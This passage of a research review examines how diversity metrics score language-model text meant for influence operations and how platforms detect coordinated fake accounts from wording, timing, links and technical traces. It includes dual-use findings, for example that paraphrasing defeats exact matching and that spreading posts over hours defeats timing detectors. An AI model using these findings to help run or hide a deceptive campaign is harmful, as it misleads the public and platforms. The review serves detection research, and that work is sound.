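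| Score | Agreement on well-written sets | Agreement on low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 67–74% | 28–40% |
| Distinct-4 | 56–62% | 66–79% |
| Entropy of word pairs | 50–59% | 66–89% |
| Mean embedding similarity | 72–74% | 70–87% |
| Vendi score with embeddings, order 1 | 73–78% | 70–88% |

Self-BLEU performed worst on incoherent text. On well-written sets, it was only a few points behind the embedding scores for two of the three models, and it matched them at about 77% on responses to a separate task, explaining why a statement made no sense. This smaller gap is more relevant to judging current models' posts, because these models rarely write gibberish. Even on well-written sets, though, self-BLEU differed from the judge's verdict on more than a quarter of pairs, and the other two lexical scores did so on about 40% or more.

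Embedding-based diversity scores also need a quality check. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary sets had an average Vendi score of 2.01, but its deliberately nonsensical sets scored 2.63. Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity should be evaluated together with quality.

### Similar content, fewer voices

An operator posing as hundreds of people needs to vary voice as well as content. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for measuring diversity, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. It scores the diversity of each group once with embeddings for meaning and once with embeddings for style.

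| Score | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Mean pairwise distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Vendi score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The models covered nearly as wide a range of meaning as the people did. The shared topics probably explain much of this, since essays on different questions will differ in content whoever writes them. In style, the people's essays were on average about four times as far apart as the models' essays. (The figures for meaning and style come from different embedding models, so 89.0 and 3.3 are not comparable with each other.)

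This suggests that an operator would find it harder to vary the voice of the posts than the points they make. Hundreds of model-written posts might raise a believable range of points and still sound as if one or two people had written them, which could help a platform detect them. But the evidence comes from only one comparison of essays, and the scores don't show how varied the models could have been with a different persona for every essay. Essays are also more formal than social media posts, where people's spelling, punctuation and slang probably differ more.

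A diversity score for pooled posts cannot distinguish consistent personas from random changes of voice. A better test would separately measure how much style varies within each persona's posts, which should be little, and how much it differs between personas, which should be a lot. The same measurements on real people's accounts could show how large each difference should be.

### Training moves words and meanings in different directions

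Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, tested six families of open models on five tasks, from translation to story writing, and measured variety in words, sentence structure and meaning separately. The correlation between lexical and semantic diversity was −0.14, so the variety of a model's words was a poor guide to the range of its meanings.

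In story writing, models given instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, used more varied words than the raw versions but less varied sentence structures and meanings. In a series of models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), lexical diversity rose with size while semantic diversity stayed flat. Ranking the models by lexical diversity would therefore have favoured the larger and instruction-tuned ones, although their stories did not cover a wider range of meaning.

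These experiments took one output for each of thousands of different inputs, so they measured how much a model's stories varied overall, not how many ways it could restate a single message. An evaluation for influence operations would need many outputs for the same input.

Checking outputs for quality can reverse the apparent effect of training on diversity. Shypula and colleagues compared models before and after preference tuning, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The tuned models' stories were less diverse when measured by similarity alone, but their effective semantic diversity was higher because far more of them were good. The tuned models' valid programs were also more repetitive, but there were so many more of them that effective semantic diversity was again higher.

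In that study, preference tuning reduced lexical diversity in programs but increased it in stories. An earlier study by Kirk and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced both lexical and semantic diversity. Guo and colleagues note that their own results differ from these, and suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Results from summaries or short stories may not apply to political posts.

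Sampling settings mostly affect word choice. When Guo and colleagues raised the temperature, lexical diversity rose and the stories became only slightly less relevant to their prompts, but semantic diversity showed no consistent trend. This matches what Tevet and Berant found with much older models. The models Guo and colleagues tested mostly kept their ranking as the temperature changed, so one fixed setting may be enough to compare them, even if it does not show each model's maximum variety.

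### Instructions can matter more than the choice of model

Guo and colleagues also added a general request for creativity to their story instructions. The request hardly changed any of the scores, and they concluded that simple changes to a prompt were unlikely to help much.

More specific instructions had a much larger effect on newer models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write metaphors about 12 topics. They compared a plain request with five alternatives chosen in advance. With the same models, the most successful alternative raised the pooled responses' effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2.

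The number of ideas rose much less. When a language model labelled the main idea of each response, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the responses that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the count of ideas is uncertain, because the labeller could not classify 20% of the original responses and around 40% of those written with the most effective instructions. An embedding score can nearly triple because of fresh imagery and phrasing, even when the responses contain few new ideas.

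*SocialForge* (Oliveri, Gadek and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a task much closer to an influence operation. The system fills an imitation social network with posts so that people who investigate such operations can practise. The researchers had one model write 2,250 French posts about a fictional country from a general description of the scenario, then another 2,250 with a fictional author and a narrower storyline for each post. They repeated both procedures to get five sets of each kind.

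The detailed instructions lowered the average similarity in meaning from 0.569 to 0.535. They reduced repeated wording more, lowering the compression ratio from 4.96 to 4.02. Self-BLEU fell from 0.025 to 0.020, but this difference was small compared with the variation between sets. A researcher using only self-BLEU might have concluded that the extra detail made no difference.

The more varied posts were not always correct. In a sample of 90 posts, human evaluators found that 86% included the details the model had received, but only 69% expressed them properly, for example by taking the right side. Oliveri and colleagues did not report the equivalent figure for the general instructions, so it is unclear whether the added variety made errors more common. They also did not use style embeddings or measure whether the posts from their 371 fictional individuals sounded like they were written by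 different people.

### Different models often give similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models would add less variety than an operator might expect. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8.

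Responses from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Those similarities are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired responses, but most random pairs answer different requests. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used responses from the original study to measure the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. A similarity of 0.75 between two models' responses therefore doesn't prove that they express the same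 idea.

The high baseline similarity between posts on one subject also lowers the Vendi score. Three posts with different ideas and a pairwise similarity of 0.7 would score 1.9, although a reader would count three. The score is exactly the effective number of distinct items only if the similarity function gives 0 to items that the researcher regards as distinct, and embeddings of posts on one subject give higher values.

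Some of the repetition was real. Even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Labelling the content directly shows the repetition more clearly. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the responses compared it to a river. The rest compared it to sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and more than 30 other things. The river is a very old metaphor, and neither study has a matched set of human answers, so whether people would be any more original is unknown.

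### Default output and a fair test

The river metaphor experiment shows why a model's default output understates its capacity for variety. Each response is a new draw from the same probabilities, and the model cannot see its earlier responses to avoid repeating them, so the most likely answer recurs while dozens of others rarely appear. Of the 37 comparisons in the experiment, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. An operator who wanted variety would try other prompts after the first plain request, so a test that uses only plain requests will tend to underestimate what the operator could get. It may also rank models wrongly if some respond to better instructions more than others do.

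Detailed instructions can make a model seem better at producing variety than it is. If a tester writes 300 personas and 75 storylines, much of the variety in the posts is the tester's own work. An operator would have to do that work too, or have a model do it. A fair test should therefore record who supplied the personas and arguments, and how long that took. Comparing a model that invented its own personas with one that was given a list would reveal little about either model.

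Testers should give each model in a comparison the same message to promote and the same information about the audience, and should spend the same amount of effort improving each model's instructions. They can use identical sampling settings for all models or the best settings they find for each model within an equal number of attempts, as long as the report states which. They should also use the same embedding models for meaning and style and the same order of the Vendi score throughout, in addition to the controls on quality, number and length that lexical scores need.

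A model that declines most requests may produce hundreds of nearly identical refusals, which would make its diversity score very low. Removing them would leave a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Evaluators can separate the ability to write varied posts from the tendency to refuse by testing a helpful-only model, a version whose training to refuse harmful requests was reduced or left out.

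The resulting scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores for reference sets of posts. Rewordings of a single post would show how low a score goes when only the wording changes, and posts with deliberately different arguments would show how high it goes on that subject. Posts by people given the same brief would show how much variety an operator could have had without the model. This last set may be the hardest to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human metaphors online in a small pilot but left them out of their comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

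## How coordinated posts are detected from their text

Varied wording makes a campaign harder to detect only if the platform's method relies on repeated wording. Published methods detect campaigns from identical posts, shared word sequences, similar meaning or a recognisable style, and a different kind of variety weakens each method.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Variety that weakens it |
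|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Posts and their times | Accounts that posted the same text | Any change of wording |
| Near-duplicate matching | Word sequences in each post | Pairs of posts that share many sequences | Between-text lexical diversity |
| Embedding similarity | Embeddings of posts | Posts or accounts close in meaning | Semantic diversity |
| Classifier for machine-written text | One text | Estimated chance that a model wrote it | A style unlike the model's usual one |
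| Classifier for campaign style | Texts from an account or website | Resemblance to a known campaign | Stylistic diversity across the campaign |

### Identical posts

Exact matching links accounts that post the same text at nearly the same time. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this method on 33 campaigns, most of which Twitter had exposed. It linked two accounts if they posted the same message, or repeatedly retweeted the same messages, within a minute of each other. The method found 74% of a campaign's accounts on average. It found more than 80% of the accounts in the Internet Research Agency's US campaign and wrongly flagged about 1% of comparable American users.

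Schoch and colleagues attribute the copying to the incentives of hired staff, who save effort when nobody checks their work. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, a blog post from the German social science institute GESIS, reports that even the agency's Black Lives Matter and right-wing personas posted 1,661 identical tweets.

A language model can produce a reworded post as easily as a copy, and exact matching misses posts with even slight rewording. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) raised this possibility when GPT-2 was the obvious example, and predicted that reworded posts would still carry the same hashtags. The 74% would not fall to zero, however, because the method also counts retweets, which involve no writing.

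Identical text doesn't prove an operation exists. After the 2020 US election, dozens of accounts posted similar tweets about moving to other cities for the same reason. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) could not establish whether this was an information operation or a joke that caught on. Genuine movements may be easier to distinguish from operations. Schoch and colleagues found that supporters of a German grassroots campaign for vaccination matched each other's posts about as rarely as random users did.

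### Shared word sequences

Near-duplicate matching finds posts that differ by a few words. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997), in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, divided each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words. If $S(A)$ and $S(B)$ are the sets of shingles in two texts, their resemblance is

$$r(A,B) = \frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}.$$

When the post "The new bus line wastes public money" is split into two-word shingles, replacing "public" with "taxpayers'" leaves the two versions sharing four of their eight distinct shingles, a resemblance of 0.50. A one-word change in a 400-word article would leave a resemblance of about 0.99. Rewording therefore hides short posts much more easily than long articles.

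Comparing every pair is slow, since a million posts form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of this work. A program gives every shingle a random number and keeps the lowest-numbered shingle from each post. The chance that it keeps the same shingle from two posts equals their resemblance, because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the program keeps the same one from both posts only if they share it. Repeating this with 100 different numberings estimates the resemblance with a typical error of 0.05 or less. The program then compares only posts from which it kept the same shingle under some of the numberings. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review* (2022) used MinHash to link the accounts of academic referees who had submitted similar reviews.

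SimHash reduces each text to a short string of ones and zeros. Each word contributes a one or a zero at every position, and the more common value goes into the string, so texts with mostly the same words get similar strings. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma) found that 64-digit strings worked well for 8 billion web pages when pages counted as near-duplicates if their strings differed by no more than three digits.

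The bus-line examples show that these methods miss shared meaning when the wording differs. The three posts in Set A make the same complaint but have no two-word shingles in common, so their resemblance is 0. Each pair in Set B has a resemblance of 0.33 because the posts share an opening, although they give three different reasons. Near-duplicate matching would therefore be more likely to link the posts in Set B than those in Set A.

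Lexical diversity scores such as self-BLEU and distinct-n are most informative about this kind of detection, because they also count shared word sequences. They can still mislead, because they summarise the whole set, while a matching program needs only a few similar pairs to link some of the accounts. If 20 posts in 1,000 were copies, the set could still score well, but the accounts that posted them would be easy to find.

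### Similar meaning

Embeddings can link posts that share no words. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) applied them to posts about the 2024 US election. The researchers averaged the similarity between each pair of users' posts within one-day windows and discarded pairs with an average below 0.95. They classified users as coordinated only if their centrality was in the top 0.5%. Centrality is high for users with strong links to other well-connected users.

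Set A's posts should be fairly close in meaning, so rewording alone gives less protection against this method. But real opponents of the bus line who think it wastes money would also write posts with similar meanings. In *TeleTwin*, for example, raw counts of matching posts ranked large genuine Telegram channels above campaign channels, because channels that cover the same events publish similar posts.

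Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this problem is in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, using 49 million tweets from state-backed campaigns in several countries and from ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarity of meaning scored 0.47 with settings from earlier research and 0.52 after tuning, the worst of five signals. Combining it with signals such as shared links and retweets, and ranking accounts by centrality, raised the average to 0.83.

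The campaigns ended by 2020, so text from modern language models cannot explain the poor result. The method for linking accounts may explain part of it, since one pair of similar tweets was enough to connect two users. Results also varied by campaign, with text-based links including 90% of the Russian accounts but only 32% of the Chinese ones.

*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) treats low lexical diversity, measured by moving-average type-token ratio, as a possible sign of coordination, and combines it with bursts of posting, repeated phrases and uniform meaning. In 353,223 records from Telegram and Reddit, the pro-Russian channel Rybar scored highest for uniform meaning but ranked last on the combined score in all six periods studied. Because Rybar writes in Russian, it had a high lexical diversity score and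 shared almost no phrases with English-language channels. The study had no confirmed cases of coordination to check the ranking against, but Rybar's result shows that a lexical score can outweigh evidence of repeated meaning for reasons unrelated to coordination.

### Machine-written text and campaign style

Classifiers for machine-written text usually judge one text at a time. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main kinds. Some are trained on labelled examples and work well on similar text, but do worse with models, subjects and languages that weren't in their training data. Others measure how predictable a text is to a reference model, since generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Another method, RAIDAR, has a model rewrite the text and measures how much changes, on the assumption that models alter machine-written text less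 than human writing.

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detectors on 505,159 AI-generated social media posts about 11 controversial topics. The detectors could identify the posts when the defender knew and had access to the models that wrote them, as research usually assumes. They were much less reliable when the posts came from a fine-tuned model (one given extra training) that its owner had kept private.

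These classifiers assess each post separately, so differences between posts do not directly affect their results. Set A would produce three results, each based on only seven words. Even a correct result would not show coordination, since people can use a model to help express their own opinions.

A campaign may also have its own style. Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the network of Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, and compared them with 2,385 mainstream press articles on similar subjects. The campaign's articles were vaguer and more negative, and fewer of their sentences contained quotations (11% on average, compared with 32% in the press). Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the press.

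On 50 of the websites, the operators had accidentally published traces of their instructions to a model. One set of instructions matched several of the measured differences, which suggests that articles written from the same instructions can share a style even when they cover different events. The comparison does not show whether this style would distinguish the campaign from genuine but highly partisan French websites, which is probably harder.

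### The PromptPasta network

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a real network whose posts varied in wording but followed a recognisable pattern. The name combines "prompt" with "copypasta". Alethea, which sells software for detecting online manipulation, found at least 400 accounts on X that together averaged 390 posts a day over 90 days. The accounts mostly supported the Trump administration and posted only replies to other people's posts.

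Replies about the same person or issue differed slightly in phrasing but repeated certain adjectives. Those about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, often called her both "honest" and "transparent". Many posts opened with the persona's politics, using phrases such as "As a conservative" or "As a patriotic American", and some also named a home state.

A person reading a few dozen of these replies together could notice the pattern, but a program that looks for shared word sequences might miss it, because two replies can use the same two adjectives in different places and share little else. Alethea's software easily matches identical posts, but the variations made the wider network harder to detect. Alethea linked accounts mainly through their attributes and posting behaviour.

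The posts also contained mistakes that more varied wording would not have prevented. One post included an error message that Alethea got Google's Gemini to reproduce word for word. Others misspelled Leavitt's first name or used the hashtag #Trump2021. An operator who checked the posts could have removed these errors without changing the network's diversity score much.

Alethea does not report how many replies its text matching missed, so the investigation shows that varied wording made detection harder but not how much harder. The repeated adjectives are weak evidence of coordination by themselves, since a real supporter of a press secretary might well call her honest.

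### Personas that may be too consistent

Consistent personas help an operator's accounts look like real people, but too much consistency might make the accounts easier to detect. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested four models small enough to run on consumer hardware: Gemma 3 27B, Gemini Nano, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B. Each model wrote as eight personas that combined a political ideology with a style, a tone and an attitude such as scepticism or curiosity.

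Four models, each writing as eight different personas, replied to 180 discussions taken from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. For each discussion, each model wrote two replies per persona, one to the opening post and one to the comment that the post's author had chosen as the best answer. This gave 11,520 replies. The experiment was offline, and Olejnik posted none of them.

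Qwen3 30B also rated how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and stance, from 1 to 5. Median ratings were between 4.1 and 4.3, and depended more on the persona than on the model. The personas also expressed their ideologies consistently across subjects. The standard deviation of a typical persona's ideology score was about 6% of its average, though it was 23% for the least stable persona.

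Arguing with another comment made the far-left and far-right personas more extreme. Depending on the model, the judge classed 42–64% of their replies to opening posts as extreme, and 69–85% of their replies to the chosen comments.

Olejnik suggests that platforms scrutinize accounts whose stance and rhetoric hardly change across contexts. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not test it. The study has no human replies for comparison, and a committed activist might be just as predictable. The judge model also had information about what each persona was supposed to be like, which a platform would not have, and it rated its own replies along with those of other models.

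The PromptPasta accounts, by contrast, took inconsistent positions. After the US Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release Jeffrey Epstein's "client list", some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision while others attacked it, and one turned against officials it had previously praised. Alethea thinks the models were following wider online discussion rather than a fixed script. Both very high and very low consistency might therefore be suspicious, but a platform would first need to know how much real people's opinions and style vary.

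Lexical diversity scores do not measure this consistency, since an account could take the same position in the same sneering tone on buses, schools and taxes while varying its words, or contradict itself every day with a small vocabulary. Olejnik calculated type-token ratios, which ranged only from 0.22 to 0.29 across the models and both kinds of reply, but describes such statistics as weak proxies for how authentic a text seems.

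### The cost of false alarms

Coordinated accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are coordinated, and a detector catches 95% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 950 coordinated accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be coordinated.

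In general, if a proportion $p$ of accounts is coordinated, and the detector flags a proportion $T$ of those and $F$ of the others, the proportion of flags that are right is

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

In this example, catching every coordinated account would barely raise the share of correct flags, which would still be about 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one innocent account in a thousand.

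Schoch and colleagues used a balanced test, with as many ordinary users as Russian accounts. Catching 80% of the Russian accounts and wrongly flagging 1% of the ordinary users therefore meant that about 99% of flags were right. At the same rates on the imaginary platform, only 7% of flags would be right. The share of ordinary users wrongly flagged might also rise there, because each person's posts could match those of many more strangers.

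A platform that acts on wrong flags may suspend real people's accounts. Researchers often set strict similarity thresholds for this reason, as in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), but these also let more reworded posts through. Varied wording can help an operator even when it doesn't fully hide the connection between posts, because a platform that relaxes its threshold to find them will also flag more people who simply agree with each other.

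In *Framing Influence*, a University of Maryland dissertation, Feehan (2026) trained a classifier to sort about 11,600 US Twitter accounts into politicians, politically engaged users and random users by their moral, emotional and partisan language. Its accuracy was about 78%. Applied to 3,168 accounts from the Internet Research Agency, it classed about 56% as random users, 43% as engaged users and 2% as politicians. Feehan argues on these grounds against punishing accounts for their content alone.

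Feehan then used the classifier's output to score how political each account's language was, and set thresholds that would catch 70% to 90% of the Russian accounts. These thresholds also flagged nearly all the US politicians and engaged users, and more than 70% of ordinary accounts. If Russian accounts made up between 0.1% and 1% of the total, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be Russian. If they made up 1%, choosing accounts at random would work at least as well.

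These figures probably understate what text can reveal, because Feehan trained the classifier to distinguish types of American account, not Russian accounts from American ones. The Russian accounts wrote much like the people they were imitating, which is stronger evidence for the argument. A rule broad enough to catch most of these accounts would probably catch many real people too.

Feehan recommends using language scores, together with evidence about coordination and where the accounts came from, to help investigators decide which accounts to examine. A detector can be valuable for this even if most of the accounts it flags are not coordinated. In the example of a million accounts, investigators who checked all 10,940 flagged accounts would find 950 coordinated ones, compared with about 11 if they checked the same number at random.

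## How coordinated accounts are detected from their behaviour

Accounts in an operation usually have a common task, such as promoting a website or making a post look popular. They tend to share the same links, repost the same messages or post at the same times, even if they never use the same words. Researchers look for these overlaps by building a coordination network, which connects accounts that behave unusually alike.

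### Building a coordination network

The general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* begins with a guess about what an operator might be doing. If the operator's aim is to promote a website, researchers record the links each account posts. For other aims, they might record reposts, hashtags, images, posting times or profile details. One of the paper's case studies used only account names and found a group of six Twitter accounts that had shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt.

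Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, begin by counting how often each account reposted each message, used each hashtag and shared each link. They leave out accounts with too little activity to judge. Sharing an obscure link is more revealing than sharing a famous one, so they multiply each count by a weight that is higher for rarer items:

$$\mathrm{idf}_j = \ln\left(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\right),$$

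where $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that used item $j$. Each account then has a list of weighted counts, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine between their lists, as with embeddings.

Suppose 1,000 accounts post links about the bus line. Two of them post the same link, which only four accounts have used, and each also posts a different news story that 500 accounts have used. Their similarity is 0.96. Another two post the same news story, which 500 accounts have used, and each also posts a different link that only four accounts have used. Their similarity is 0.04, although the accounts in both pairs have one of their two links in common.

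Researchers then keep only the strong connections. They can set a minimum similarity, test whether the similarity could be a coincidence, or count only actions close together in time, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024). A minimum similarity can mislead because busy accounts overlap by chance. In data on a Cuban operation, two accounts that each used ten hashtags at random, in proportion to the hashtags' popularity, would typically have a similarity of about 0.2, while two accounts with 500 uses each would have one above 0.9.

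Silva and colleagues therefore compare each real pair with 100,000 random pairs that are equally active. If $\beta$ of the random pairs are at least as similar as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1+\beta}{1+100{,}000}.$$

Two pairs of accounts in the Cuban data each had a similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, $p$ was below 0.01, which suggests coordination, but for the more active pair it was above 0.9, so their similarity was not unusual.

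Each pair of accounts has one value of $p$ for reposts, one for hashtags and one for links. Multiplying them can reveal coordination that no single value would. For example, three values of 0.05, each only mildly suspicious, give 0.000125. The product is useful for ranking, but it is not a true probability because accounts that repost the same messages are also likely to use the same hashtags. Multiplying again across all of an account's connections gives a score for that account. To find groups, researchers can instead drop the weak connections and look for clusters of accounts that remain connected.

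This method uses the hashtags and links in posts but not the rest of their text. If an operator had a model reword every post and changed nothing else, the scores would stay the same.

### Results on known operations

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine state-backed operations. The best version had an average AUC (the probability of ranking an operation's account above an ordinary one) of about 0.75. Results ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one to 0.34 for one of the Iranian ones, where ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the operation's accounts. About half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts had too little qualifying activity to score.

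A campaign may also leave none of the traces that researchers choose to record. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined five kinds of similarity, but hashtags, links and images produced no connections strong enough to keep. The network depended entirely on reposts and the words in the posts, so varied wording might have affected detection. The available traces also differ between platforms. TikTok users can build on each other's videos with features called Duet and Stitch, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* found that these interactions often reflected ordinary engagement.

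### Traces that only platforms see

Outside researchers work mostly from public posts, but a platform can also see the devices, internet addresses and phone numbers behind its accounts, and who paid for their advertisements. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes several operators who tried to disguise this information. One Russian network used phone numbers that matched its personas' supposed locations and hid its internet addresses. Meta still traced it to people in Russia, some of whom it had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency. An Iranian network kept separate staff and devices for each of its fake news brands, but Meta still found links to people in Iran.

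Changes to accounts can also reveal coordination. Before Hungary's 2026 election, another Russian network renamed previously dormant Facebook Pages all at once. Companies also exchange leads. Meta found a network built around a fake think tank after OpenAI shared information about it.

Meta rarely explains which signal exposed a particular network, probably because operators could use the explanation to evade detection. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much each kind of evidence contributed.

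### How far enforcement depends on content

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the policy "agnostic of content or ideology", so a false post by a real person acting alone does not break this rule. An earlier version covered only operators who mainly sought to manipulate public debate, but the current one does not require that aim.

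Repeated content can be evidence of coordinated behaviour. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, Meta noticed accounts posting identical narratives in very quick succession and treated this as a sign of automation. Under its *inauthentic sharing* rule, Meta also reduces the reach of posts when seemingly unrelated accounts distribute the same content at high rates. Varied wording could weaken both signals.

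The evidence other companies rely on is harder to determine. Entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) give the number of YouTube channels removed and the message they promoted, but not the evidence that the channels were coordinated. For example, one entry reports the removal of 57 channels that supported Bangladesh and criticised the Indian government.

Every network in Meta's latest report used generative AI in some form. Meta says it found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. One network, an influence-for-hire business in Israel with 1,044 Instagram accounts, used AI to write comments that suited the posts they appeared under. The comments presumably varied in wording, but they were meant to make the network's own main accounts look popular, and that pattern does not depend on wording.

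This is good evidence that AI-written text alone does not protect an operation from detection. It is weaker evidence that Meta catches most operations, because the report covers only those Meta found. Outside tests suggest that platforms' defences are uneven. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, ordered fake comments on advertisements and measured how many appeared. After 72 hours, Instagram had 340% of the expected number, X about 25%, YouTube about 21% and TikTok none. Facebook resisted them much better than Instagram, although Meta owns both. A platform that lets commercial fake comments through may also miss some political operations, though the two are different kinds of activity.

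### Separating wording from timing

Real operations usually vary in many ways at once, so they cannot show how much varied wording helps on its own. *TeleTwin* provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers collected just over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts in 2025. They had a language model write fictional campaigns and added them first to the collected messages and later to a simulated Telegram. They posted nothing on Telegram itself.

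In the test with real messages, each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most campaigns, four more that promoted an invented story. Depending on the campaign, the channels told the story in identical copies, paraphrases, paraphrases split between English and Russian, or versions in each channel's own voice. They posted either within five minutes of each other or over six hours. Some campaigns shared a link, and some took place during the Iran–Israel war of June 2025, when real channels were busiest. The researchers tested 20 combinations of these settings and generated each one three times.

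Five detectors looked for identical text, shared words, similar meaning, shared links, and channels that repeatedly posted in the same two minutes. The table gives the AUC for campaigns with ten channels and no links.

| Style | Posting times | Identical text | Shared words | Similar meaning | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Within 5 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Copies | Over 6 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
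| Paraphrases | Within 5 minutes | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrases | Over 6 hours | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Two languages | Within 5 minutes | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Two languages | Over 6 hours | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Personas | Within 5 minutes | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Personas | Over 6 hours | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Paraphrasing made the identical-text detector useless but left the timing detector at 0.95, so a campaign with very varied wording was still easy to find if its channels posted at about the same time. Spreading posts over six hours made the timing detector useless but barely affected the text detectors.

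The shared-words detector is the closest of the five to a lexical diversity score. Paraphrasing made it less effective, but it still worked in some conditions. It did worse when there was less to match. For paraphrases spread over six hours, its AUC was 0.63 with five channels and 0.95 with twenty. With ten channels and a vague story without distinctive names, its AUC was 0.74. The persona versions were no harder to match than the paraphrases, possibly because 3–6% of them were accidental copies. The link detector scored 1.00 when the campaign shared a link and about 0.5 when it did not.

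Comparing the meaning of posts worked for every campaign with four promotional posts per channel a day, whatever the style, timing or language. It did much worse when each channel published only one a day. The AUC was 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for personas, but on average at most one of the ten channels ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Catching eight of the ten persona channels would also have meant flagging 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32, and some political communities would have been flagged far more than others.

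The channels' posting frequency therefore mattered more than their wording. Variety may have made some difference when a campaign posted rarely, since personas were harder to detect than paraphrases at one post a day.

The surrounding messages were real, but the researchers counted all 195 real channels as independent, and nobody knows whether some of them coordinate. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use older accounts. The detectors also had no information about devices, phone numbers or internet addresses, so a platform with that data might do better.

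### The simulated Telegram

For the second test, the researchers had the model Qwen2.5-72B simulate 100 of the channels, based on each one's past posts. The simulated channels read each other's posts and real posts from 20 official and state media channels. On the first day of the June war, the simulated channels' coverage of the conflict roughly doubled, although no instruction mentioned a war, while real coverage rose more than tenfold.

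None of the five detectors worked in the simulation. The meaning detector, which had found the paraphrased campaign perfectly among real messages, had an AUC of about 0.6. This was partly because campaign channels published more cover posts, about 45 a day, but mainly because the ordinary channels resembled each other too much. Their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of the real channels, so the whole network looked like one campaign. Real platforms could develop a milder version of this problem if more people write posts with the same few models.

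In the simulation, the researchers put the paraphrased campaign in some channels' feeds. In each of two runs, 15 ordinary channels restated its claims, and the meaning detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. Similarity of content cannot distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded, although account histories might.

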